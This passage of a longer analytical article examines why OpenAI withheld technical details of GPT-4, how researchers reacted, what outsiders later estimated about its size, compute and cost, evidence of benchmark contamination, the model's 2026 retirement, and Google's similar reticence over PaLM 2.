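Some observers suspected that OpenAI withheld details of its training data partly to reduce its legal risk, a reason the company had not given. Much of the web text in training data is probably under copyright, and a published list of sources could serve as evidence in court. Vincent pointed out that artists and the stock-photo company Getty Images were already suing several makers of image generators over their training data.

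Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was one reason for the secrecy. "My view of this is that training data is technology," Sutskever said, adding that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. Sutskever did not reply.

The claim that data is technology is reasonable, because choosing, cleaning and weighting text takes skill, but it does not rule out a legal motive. Even the GPT-3 paper, which disclosed much else, did not identify OpenAI's two collections of books. Legal caution seems a better explanation for that omission than competition, although nothing OpenAI said at the time confirms it.

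The lack of an answer about piracy is weak evidence, because a company's lawyers would probably advise against a definitive statement about so much text even if they knew of no problem in it. Copyright concerns can't explain why OpenAI withheld the parameter count, the chips or the training compute, but they may well have been another reason it said so little about the data.

### Who should decide

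Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for not sharing more, but that there were also valid concerns about the centralisation of power. She objected to OpenAI making the decision itself, saying "It shouldn't be up to individual companies". She wanted agreed rules on what developers should do, and independent third parties to scrutinise the risks of particular models and whether to release them.

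Sutskever did not disagree with much of this. At Stanford he said the main argument for open source was that it prevents the concentration of power, and he hoped for government rules under which someone would verify or certify powerful models. But OpenAI planned only to consult advisers it chose, while under Whittlestone's proposal OpenAI would not set the rules.

Her argument holds even if OpenAI was sincere. A company that profits from secrecy is badly placed to judge how much secrecy safety requires, and outsiders can't check its judgement without seeing what it has withheld.

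### What came out later

Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming among other things that it had abandoned its commitment to openness. OpenAI (2024) responded in March by publishing old emails. In one, from January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

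Sutskever was responding to an article about the danger of open-sourcing everything. He warned that someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could build an unsafe AI that then improved very fast. Technical details would be useful to someone that well equipped. The safety argument was more than seven years old when he gave it to The Verge, so he had not made it up to excuse a commercial decision.

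UPI (2024) quotes a part of the email that OpenAI left out of the main text of its post. In it, Sutskever gave a less flattering reason for openness, calling sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The email also affects how to interpret "We were wrong", because it shows that Sutskever was already planning for OpenAI to become less open within a month of its founding.

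The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Adi Robertson reported in The Verge that OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about the "Yup" email and whether his company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced models. "No, but it will," Musk said. Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the technology or put safety first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

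In its closing argument, OpenAI said that it removed "open source" from its stated mission in 2022 and that it was not open source because it did not want to accelerate competitors' progress, according to *Live updates*, a running account by the local television station KTVU. This is a reporter's loose paraphrase, so the exact wording is not strong evidence. It agrees with what Sutskever said in 2023, though the worry about acceleration could be commercial, about safety, or both.

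The verdict did not settle the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes this result as essentially a technicality. Musk said he would appeal.

### The forecast about open source

Sutskever's prediction has not come true. Nearly four years later, people still disagree about whether open-sourcing AI is wise, including at OpenAI. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead with models whose weights anyone could download, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether he would consider publishing the company's research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reports that he was in favour, and that the words quoted in the headline were about the company's record on openness. He added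 that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was not the highest priority, according to a blog post, Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025).

OpenAI released open-weight models later that year. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September 2026 the company called for international safety standards and said the discussions must cover both open and closed models. This suggests that OpenAI does not think everyone has given up on open models.

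Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, leaned towards openness in early 2025, just as an open competitor was doing well. Models were far more capable by then than in March 2023, so the safety reason for secrecy should have been stronger. His remarks are therefore also evidence against the idea that safety would gradually replace competition as the reason for secrecy.

At Stanford, Sutskever made the more careful claim that releasing models is great at low capability but becomes irresponsible at some higher level. He did not say where that level was, so nobody can yet disprove the claim. By November 2025 he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He said in an interview that he had ideas about how models could learn as efficiently as people do, but that it was no longer possible to speak freely about such things (The Decoder, 2025).

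## How researchers reacted in 2023

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, tweeted the paragraph in which OpenAI declined to give details of the model. His thread went viral, and he reposted it a week later as *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023). Many people made fun of the company's name. Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute in London wrote that he didn't mind OpenAI sharing nothing, but that it should at least rename itself "ClosedAI" (Mollman, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, 2023). Researchers also made several more serious complaints, some much stronger than others.

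### Results that others could not reproduce

Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, said in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that she found it hard, as a scientist, to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She told Nature that closed models were "dead-ends in science" because OpenAI could keep building on its research but the wider community could not.

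The day after the release, VentureBeat interviewed William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes an open-source tool for training models. He said that when academics report a benchmark score, they also give readers a way to check it, usually with public code and a description of the data. He said OpenAI's report looked like an academic paper but gave readers no way to check its results, and he called this "masquerading as research".

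Falcon was right that nobody could rebuild GPT-4 from the report, but he went too far in saying that there was no way to validate its scores. Anyone with access to the model could give it public test questions and count the right answers. They couldn't find out why a score was high, since only OpenAI could search the training data for the questions. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was more careful in *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT*. He was pleased that OpenAI had used exams written for people, but said it was hard to judge how impressive the results were without the technical details.

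Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, found the secrecy understandable. He told IEEE Spectrum that very few research groups could build such a model even if OpenAI published everything, but its competitors could. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds complained in the same article that other researchers could not build on OpenAI's work and the secrecy made the system harder to debug and test.

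Cristianini's point does not fully answer Cohn's, because a group that can't afford to train a large model can still learn from how someone else trained one. For example, the Chinchilla guideline on how much text a model of a given size needs helped the whole field. But DeepMind, which developed the guideline, was also a rival of OpenAI with enough money to act on such findings. Falcon gave Anthropic as another example, saying it had replicated many of OpenAI's results because it knew the recipe. He thought OpenAI was now trying to prevent a repeat.

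### Not knowing where the model would fail

Schmidt cared more about knowing where not to use GPT-4 than about rebuilding it. He argued that training data shapes a model's output, so people need to know what is in the data to identify the model's biases. He told Vincent that he would not trust a self-driving car that had no training in snow.

His thread used GPT-2 as an example. OpenAI had disclosed that it chose the web pages for GPT-2's training data by looking at votes on Reddit, so other people could build an imitation of the dataset, called OpenWebText. Nomic then published a map of OpenWebText, and Schmidt wrote that it was "crazy easy to find awful stuff" in it. Nobody could do the same for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not identify the sources of GPT-4's training data or describe its filters in enough detail.

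Claudi Bockting, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, worried that such models could be far more biased than people. She told Nature that it is very hard to be accountable for something you cannot oversee. Falcon asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

A description of GPT-4's training data would help testers decide where to look for failures. Testers can study a model's behaviour without one, just as they can learn how a car handles snow by driving it in snow. OpenAI tested GPT-4 at length and described the results in the system card. But testers can only check for problems they think of, and a language model can fail in far more ways than a car.

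OpenAI had disclosed that the training text was mostly English and nearly all from before the end of September 2021, so Schmidt overstated his case when he wrote that it had disclosed "nothing" about the training set. These details are the kind of warning he wanted, since they suggest that the model will be weaker in other languages and on recent events. But even a table like the one in the GPT-3 paper would not have satisfied him, because a reader can learn very little about bias from knowing that 60% of the training mix is filtered web pages. To assess bias, outsiders need the data itself or a close description of it.

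Developers of open-weight models can also withhold details such as training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open model downloads, found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from more than 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### A product launch in the form of a paper

Wolf called OpenAI's scientific communication "akin to press releases for products". David Picard, an AI researcher at the École des Ponts ParisTech, tweeted that the technical report contained "no technical information whatsoever". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Vice that the name "technical report" was misleading for the same reason. Schmidt noted that OpenAI had used the page template of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for a document it posted on its own website with the company as the author.

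Picard and Kambhampati were exaggerating. Other developers could learn from OpenAI's passages on predicting loss, finding contaminated exam questions and grading replies with GPT-4.

Still, the report fell well short of what the field expected of a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for research on language technology, made all authors fill in a checklist for its 2023 conference. According to *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023), authors had to state whether they had reported the number of parameters, the total computing budget, the computing infrastructure, and how they had recruited and paid any human annotators. OpenAI would have had to answer no to nearly all of these questions.

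Falcon's complaint was about how OpenAI presented the GPT-4 report, and OpenAI could have resolved it by calling the document a product brochure, without revealing anything more about the model. He conceded that OpenAI had "every right" as a company to stop others from copying its models. He would not have minded a plain claim that its product was better, because readers know to be skeptical of such claims. He also did not object to the launch of ChatGPT, although OpenAI had published even less about that model.

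### Undisclosed costs

Luccioni also told Vice that OpenAI had hidden GPT-4's impact on people and the environment by not disclosing the hours that human evaluators and annotators worked or the emissions from training.

To estimate the emissions from training, outsiders multiply together the number of chips, their average power use, the length of the training run and the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. OpenAI gave none of these figures. It described how trainers wrote and ranked replies, but not how many people did this work, how long the work took or how much they were paid.

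Competition could explain why OpenAI withheld the energy figures. A rival that knew how much electricity the training run used could guess the type of chip and roughly estimate the training compute. Total emissions would reveal less, because they also depend on how the electricity was generated. Luccioni's complaint is strongest on labour, because it is harder to see what a rival would gain from knowing the annotators' pay and working conditions, and safety is no reason to hide them.

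### The critics' interests and the case for OpenAI

Several of the critics worked for companies that benefit from openness. Luccioni and Wolf were at Hugging Face, which was working on an open model that, like GPT-4, would handle both text and images. Schmidt's thread linked to maps made with Nomic's own product. Stability AI's open image generator competed with OpenAI's, and the company's head, Emad Mostaque, publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source projects. Falcon said his company did not compete with OpenAI, but that many of the people tweeting did and were mostly upset because they wouldn't be able to replicate the results.

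University researchers made many of the same criticisms, so commercial interest cannot account for all of them. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that the secrecy did not surprise her and accused OpenAI of ignoring "the most basic risk mitigation strategies". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech rejected Sutskever's explanation. He wrote that others with resources could do anything OpenAI was doing, so the company was just protecting its place in the market. If he was right, withholding the details could delay rivals but not stop them, which also weakens the safety argument.

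Many researchers were impressed by the model itself. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI called it "the standard by which all foundation models will be evaluated". Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Nature that GPT-4 and its successors could change the infrastructure of science almost as much as the internet had.

White, one of OpenAI's red-team testers, had used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). This is good evidence that scientists can find serious risks without knowing a model's size or training data. But OpenAI chose the testers, and the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) notes that it paid them.

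Access of this kind also limits what researchers can study. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) sorted researchers' uses of language models into eight types. Only one, prompting, works equally well without the weights. They found 137 papers that used closed models, and the researchers in those papers did almost nothing but prompt them. Work such as examining a model's internals or adding to its training mostly required open weights.

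### Closed models as baselines

Etzioni's praise pointed to a practical problem. If GPT-4 was the new standard, reviewers would expect researchers to use it as a baseline, meaning a model they compare new methods with.

In April 2023, Anna Rogers, who co-wrote the ACL's 2023 policies, argued that closed models should not become a universal baseline like BERT, an earlier Google model with open weights. Willison's blog post about her argument, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes her as writing that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". She proposed that reviewers should not be allowed to require comparisons with models that are not open and reasonably reproducible.

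Suppose a student invents a new way to summarise news articles, and GPT-4 scores higher than the student's method. GPT-4 may have a better design or more training data, or it may have seen the test articles during training. The student has no way to tell, and so learns little about the new method from the comparison.

Rogers's proposal became policy in her field. The list of poor reasons for rejecting a paper in the ACL's 2023 guidelines did not mention closed models. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises peer review for the society's conferences, has since added an item on them. Under it, reviewers should ask for a comparison with a closed model only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claims, and authors can report reviewers who ignore this. Rogers probably contributed to the change, since she wrote the October 2024 update of the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, which cover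 the people who oversee reviewers.

Under the rule, authors can use closed models but cannot be required to. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models.

Researchers also described in more detail how closed models cause problems. A company can change or withdraw a model at any time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, each had a March and a June version in 2023, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between versions of the same model. A chatbot may also include hidden instructions, filters and web search, so outsiders can't tell whether the model or something around it produced a result. Users generally see only the text, not the full set of probabilities behind it.

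Michaelov and colleagues still accept closed models for some purposes. Researchers can use one to show that some system can do a task, to produce mathematical proofs or other answers that others can check, or to study how a widely used product affects people. These exceptions show that Rogers's claim was too sweeping, since someone who wants to know how GPT-4 affects its users has to study GPT-4.

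Researchers have moved towards open models, though probably not because of this argument. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in research. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Much of the recent growth in open-weight models came from Chinese ones, especially Alibaba's Qwen, and researchers at Chinese institutions had more than twice the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Dunivin concludes that this was not a general turn towards open science. GPT was still a common baseline in 2026, when 64.6% of papers that compared several families included it, more than any other family.

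Medical researchers still relied heavily on closed models. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most frequently used models. Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions, and GPT-4 was the most common. In 42% of the mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the API shutdown date for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. After a shutdown, researchers can no longer rerun experiments on the model through the API, even if they recorded their prompts.

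### The precedent

Falcon told VentureBeat that OpenAI was setting a "bad precedent". He worried most about new companies whose founders did not come from academia, because they would see no reason to tell people what they were doing. Kambhampati told Vice that research on large models seemed to be entering a "proprietary" phase, with other companies following OpenAI's example.

Later reports can test this prediction. If it was right, developers that published model details before March 2023 should since have stopped doing so for their strongest models. Google and Meta are the most useful cases. Google had published PaLM's size, chips and training data in 2022, and Falcon named both companies as still open about their methods. A start-up that had never published such details would be a less useful case, because it has no earlier practice to compare.

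It is harder to show that OpenAI caused any such change, because other companies faced the same competition after ChatGPT and might have become more secretive anyway. The best evidence of influence would be a developer citing OpenAI's example. A developer withholding the same items and giving the same two reasons would be weaker evidence.

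## What outsiders later worked out about GPT-4

OpenAI has never confirmed how many parameters GPT-4 has, but journalists, analysts and researchers have published figures for most of what the company withheld. Most of these figures come from unnamed sources, and very few come from anyone at OpenAI speaking on the record. The rest are calculations, often based on what the unnamed sources said.

### Size and architecture

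Ten days after the launch, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The article was about Musk's break with OpenAI, and it gives the model's size in one sentence without attributing it to anyone. The reporter had interviewed eight people about the break. The Decoder described all eight as sources for the parameter count, though the article does not say this. OpenAI declined to comment.

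By the summer, people were circulating a larger parameter count and a design for GPT-4. In one version, it was a mixture of experts made up of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. In July, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published a paid report, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), and its contents soon leaked onto Twitter. According to The Decoder's summary of the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, only two of which process each token. This matched most of what the programmer George Hotz and others had already said.

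The two versions give different numbers of experts but about the same total, since 16 × 111 billion is also about 1.78 trillion. Two experts of 111 billion parameters add up to 222 billion, about the size of one expert in the earlier version, so that version may be a garbled account of the same design. Their agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions could come from the same person.

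The leaked summary also put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens of text and code, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*. It named two collections of web pages, Common Crawl and RefinedWeb, and repeated speculation about Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and textbooks. The mention of RefinedWeb is probably wrong, because the developers of another model, Falcon, published that dataset in June 2023, ten months after GPT-4 finished training. The list of data sources therefore deserves less trust than the parameter count.

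Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because "what they've built is replicable", not because of existential risk. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. If their figures were right, rivals could read a fairly full description of the model four months after its launch, but could not be sure it was accurate.

Academic researchers have also shown that outsiders can recover some architectural facts about closed models through ordinary public access.

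### Estimating the training compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how developers train AI models, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 67 times GPT-3's. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff arrive at such numbers. They prefer to count operations from the parameters and tokens, but when a developer has not published these, they can start from the hardware instead:

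training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

None of GPT-4's inputs is official. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's blog post, gives about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. The A100's peak speed is public, at 312 trillion operations per second for the number format that developers commonly used at the time. Taking the middle of the range for the time, the estimate goes like this:

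1. 25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds a day gives about 2.05 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
2. Multiplying by 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, if the chips never had to wait.
3. At 33% utilisation, this comes to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is uncertain mainly because the number of chips and the length of the run are secondhand. If OpenAI used half as many chips for the same time, the estimate is double the true figure. Utilisation matters less, since raising it from 30% to 50% raises the estimate from 1.9 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

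Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, the least certain of its three grades. The 90% interval for that grade runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 is about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is probably too wide, because its low end is only about twice GPT-3's training compute, which seems far too little for a model that performed so much better.

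Klu's figure of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP can be checked against the leaked architecture using the GPT-3 paper's rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters active for each token count. Two experts of 111 billion parameters each and 13 trillion tokens give 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Every token also passes through some shared parameters, such as those for attention. If there were about 54 billion of these, the compute would match Klu's figure and the model would have 1.83 trillion parameters in total. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters as active would wrongly give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 6.5 times Klu's figure.

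The leaked numbers fit together well, which carelessly invented numbers probably wouldn't. But someone who knew the rule could have calculated one number from the others. The check can't confirm the leak, because all its inputs are unofficial.

### Estimates from test scores

Epoch AI also has a method for estimating the training compute of models whose developers have disclosed almost nothing. Its staff collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute, and for each benchmark they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then use each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question, and take the median across benchmarks as the final estimate.

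To test this method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model had used 1.0 × 10^24. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B was much closer, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true value of 3.8 × 10^25.

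Epoch AI used this method for a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but not for the original GPT-4. The method would not have suited GPT-4 very well. Developers get more out of the same compute every year, so curves fitted to newer models would underestimate an older model's compute. Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that has seen the test questions will seem to have used more compute than it did.

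Others have tried to infer the size of OpenAI's models from their speed and price, since larger models are slower or more expensive to run. Epoch AI used this reasoning to estimate that GPT-4o has about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, or roughly 200 billion, and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The 200 billion figure also depends on GPT-4's size, which is unconfirmed.

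Despite the uncertainty, people in the field now use GPT-4's training compute as a unit of measurement. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could do 23 such runs a month. The start-up Inflection reported training Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Inflection might have had private information about GPT-4, but it may just as well have relied on an outside estimate like Epoch AI's.

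An outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute also lets readers convert the relative compute scale on the GPT-4 report's charts to absolute values. If the total was 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI used at most 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP to train each of the small models from which it predicted the final loss, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute.

### What the training cost

The only official figure for the cost of training GPT-4 comes from a remark Altman made at an MIT event in April 2023. Asked whether it had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He also said that people paid too much attention to parameter counts, which he compared to the race for faster clock speeds in computer chips around 2000.

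The leaked SemiAnalysis figure was lower, at about $63 million. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made the most careful independent estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They put the final training run at about $40 million, although they estimated that the chips and other hardware had cost $800 million to buy.

The difference between $40 million and $800 million is mostly a matter of accounting. OpenAI and Microsoft could keep using the hardware after training GPT-4, so for the lower figure Cottier and colleagues counted only the value it lost during the training run. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year (0.14 orders of magnitude) as better chips come out.

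About $800 million spread over 25,000 chips is $32,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Training probably began in May 2022, about 1.7 years after customers could first get A100s, and by then each chip and its share of the equipment were worth around $18,000. A 95-day run uses about 57 million chip-hours, or 6,500 chip-years. The formula multiplies the chip-years by the starting value and by a depreciation rate of 0.32 a year, which gives about $38 million. Electricity accounts for most of the remaining cost.

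Cottier and colleagues put the 90% interval for estimates of this kind at 0.3 to 4 times the central value, so the final run could have cost from $12 million to $160 million. Estimates based on the price of renting chips were about twice as high on average. The researchers considered these less reliable for a company with its own hardware or a special deal, as OpenAI had with Microsoft.

Altman's figure is compatible with theirs if it covered more than the final run. OpenAI also had to pay for experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of the whole project at $90 million. For the four models they studied in this way, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total development cost, which implies roughly $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4. Altman's "more than $100 million" fits that range, but he didn't say what he was counting.

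The table grades the main claims. "Confirmed" means OpenAI or its chief executive has said so publicly, "reported" means the claim rests on unofficial accounts, and "inferred" means someone calculated it.

| Item | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Confirmed |
| Architecture | Mixture of 16 experts, two active per token | Reported |
| Size | 1 trillion parameters | Reported, but unlikely if the later account is right |
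| Size | About 1.8 trillion parameters | Reported |
| Hardware | Supercomputer designed with Microsoft's Azure division | Confirmed |
| Hardware | About 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days | Reported |
| Training data | About 13 trillion tokens | Reported |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Inferred from unofficial hardware figures |
| Cost | More than $100 million | Confirmed, without a breakdown |
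| Cost of the final run | About $40 million | Inferred |

A year after the launch, Fortune (2024) still gave a range of 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters. The higher number is still a rumour, but it has better support because it came with a detailed description of the model's design and is consistent with the compute estimate.

### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's exam results were easier to examine than its training, because some of the bodies that run the exams publish how people score. OpenAI had placed GPT-4's 298 points on the Uniform Bar Exam around the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez checked this in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) and found that the answer depends heavily on whom one compares it with:

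| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the exam in Illinois in February | near the 90th | |
| People taking it in July | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

Many people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and they tend to score lower than other candidates, so beating 90% of February candidates is less impressive than it sounds. First-time candidates are a fairer comparison group for a claim about law graduates, and people who passed are the right group for a claim about lawyers.

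Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but questioned the grading of the essays. He calculated his percentiles from the reported score of 298, so they would be too high if the graders had been generous. Even so, 298 is a clear pass, and his analysis shows only that "top 10%" was a poor description of the score.

### Coding problems from before and after the cut-off

OpenAI had disclosed that nearly all of GPT-4's training data dated from before the end of September 2021. This gave outsiders a way to look for contamination without seeing the data. A model that has memorised solutions should do much worse on programming problems published just after the cut-off than on similar ones published just before, while a model that has learned to program should do about as well on both.

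Shortly after the launch, the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021 but none from after September 12. When they gave it only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

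These were small, informal tests, but the result is hard to explain without memorisation, since Codeforces did not make its easy problems harder that week. OpenAI's own results also fit this explanation. GPT-4's Codeforces rating was below the 5th percentile, which would be strange if the model could really solve the site's easy problems.

The tests do not show that GPT-4 had memorised its other exams. Codeforces problems and solutions are widely available online, whereas OpenAI's search found no bar exam questions in the training data. The tests also do not show how much memorisation contributed to any particular score. When GPT-4 solves an old problem and fails a new one, it may have seen the exact solution, a discussion of it, or dozens of close variants, and only someone with the training data can find out which.

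OpenAI's own search could miss reworded questions, and outsiders cannot run a better one. Comparing scores by date only partly replaces such a search, because it needs a steady supply of new questions of similar difficulty, which contest sites provide but a fixed benchmark such as MMLU does not. Since only "nearly all" of the training data comes from before the cut-off, it may include some later text, so even a good score on a question from 2022 would not prove that GPT-4 had never seen it.

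### The withdrawal of GPT-4

OpenAI has since withdrawn the model these estimates and tests covered. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, access to the original March 2023 version ended on March 26, 2026. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), in the Brazilian magazine BIT, reported that the June 2023 version followed on October 23. OpenAI had announced the second shutdown six months ahead, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. It recommended a version of GPT-5.6 as a replacement.

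OpenAI also shut down the versions of GPT-4 that customers had fine-tuned. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer pleaded with the company to keep the fine-tuned models, on which many people had spent a lot of time. Another was thinking of moving to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models. Batista warned that a replacement might not behave the same way. OpenAI says customers may sometimes be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but that is of little use to a researcher who wants to run a few hundred prompts on it.

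The shutdown makes the remaining uncertainty harder to reduce. Nobody can repeat the Codeforces tests through the standard API with a larger sample, or test GPT-4 with new methods for inferring a model's architecture. Researchers have only the answers that people saved while it was running.

OpenAI's shutdown notices contain no model details, although its original reasons for withholding them have weakened. A rival would gain little from the parameter count of a model that finished training in 2022 and that OpenAI no longer considers worth offering. Publishing the number also seems unlikely to do harm now that far more capable models are on sale. Some details could still have commercial value if OpenAI's newer models share parts of GPT-4's design or data. Naming the data sources might also still carry a legal risk, which is the possible motive for secrecy that has weakened least.

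## Google's PaLM 2 report

Google announced PaLM 2 at its developer conference on May 10, 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and published a technical report the same day. When Google introduced the original PaLM a year earlier, it had stated the number of parameters, training tokens and chips. PaLM 2 was therefore the first test of whether another large laboratory would start withholding details it used to publish.

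Google withheld most details of PaLM 2. TechCrunch wrote on launch day that Google, "similar to OpenAI", had given few details of how it trained the model. The announcement named only Google's TPU v4 chips and JAX, the software it used with them.

### What Google disclosed

The technical report contained somewhat more than the announcement:

| Item | PaLM (April 2022) | PaLM 2 (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
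| Architecture | Dense transformer | Transformer; no further details |
| Size | 540 billion parameters | Largest version "significantly smaller" than PaLM |
| Hardware | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | TPU v4 chips, number not given |
| Training compute | About 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | More than PaLM |
| Training data | 780 billion tokens | More than PaLM; kinds of text, but no token count or share for each kind |

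Synced's *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances* (2023) gives the number of chips used for PaLM. Most of the entries for PaLM 2 come from *Compute-intensive models*, a table in Epoch AI's database that quotes the report. One quoted line mentions small, medium and large versions and says, without giving a reason, that further details of size and architecture are "withheld from external publication".

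Google's launch post, *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023), listed four sizes instead of three: Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. It didn't give parameter counts either. Google told TechCrunch that a small version could process 20 tokens a second on a phone, but wouldn't say which phone.

Google was more open about the kinds of text in the training data. It listed web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations, and reported a higher share of non-English text than in earlier large models. Ghahramani wrote that the text covered more than 100 languages and included scientific papers and public source code. Google also said it had trained the model with a mixture of objectives similar to UL2, an earlier Google method in which a model learns both to fill in missing passages and to continue a text.

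The PaLM 2 report lists kinds of text, such as "books" and "web documents", but doesn't say which books or websites Google used, or how much of each. Gradient Flow's *What You Need to Know About GPT-4 and PaLM 2* is therefore too generous to Google when it says that PaLM 2's data sources, unlike GPT-4's, are explicitly described. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scores developers on 100 disclosure indicators, gave both GPT-4 and PaLM 2 20% on data and 14% on compute.

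### What readers could work out from the report

On launch day, Willison (2023) quoted the report's most informative passage: the largest PaLM 2 is significantly smaller than the largest PaLM "but uses more training compute". OpenAI had also described compute only in relative terms, but it compared smaller models with GPT-4, whose compute was secret. Google had already published figures for PaLM, so readers could calculate from them.

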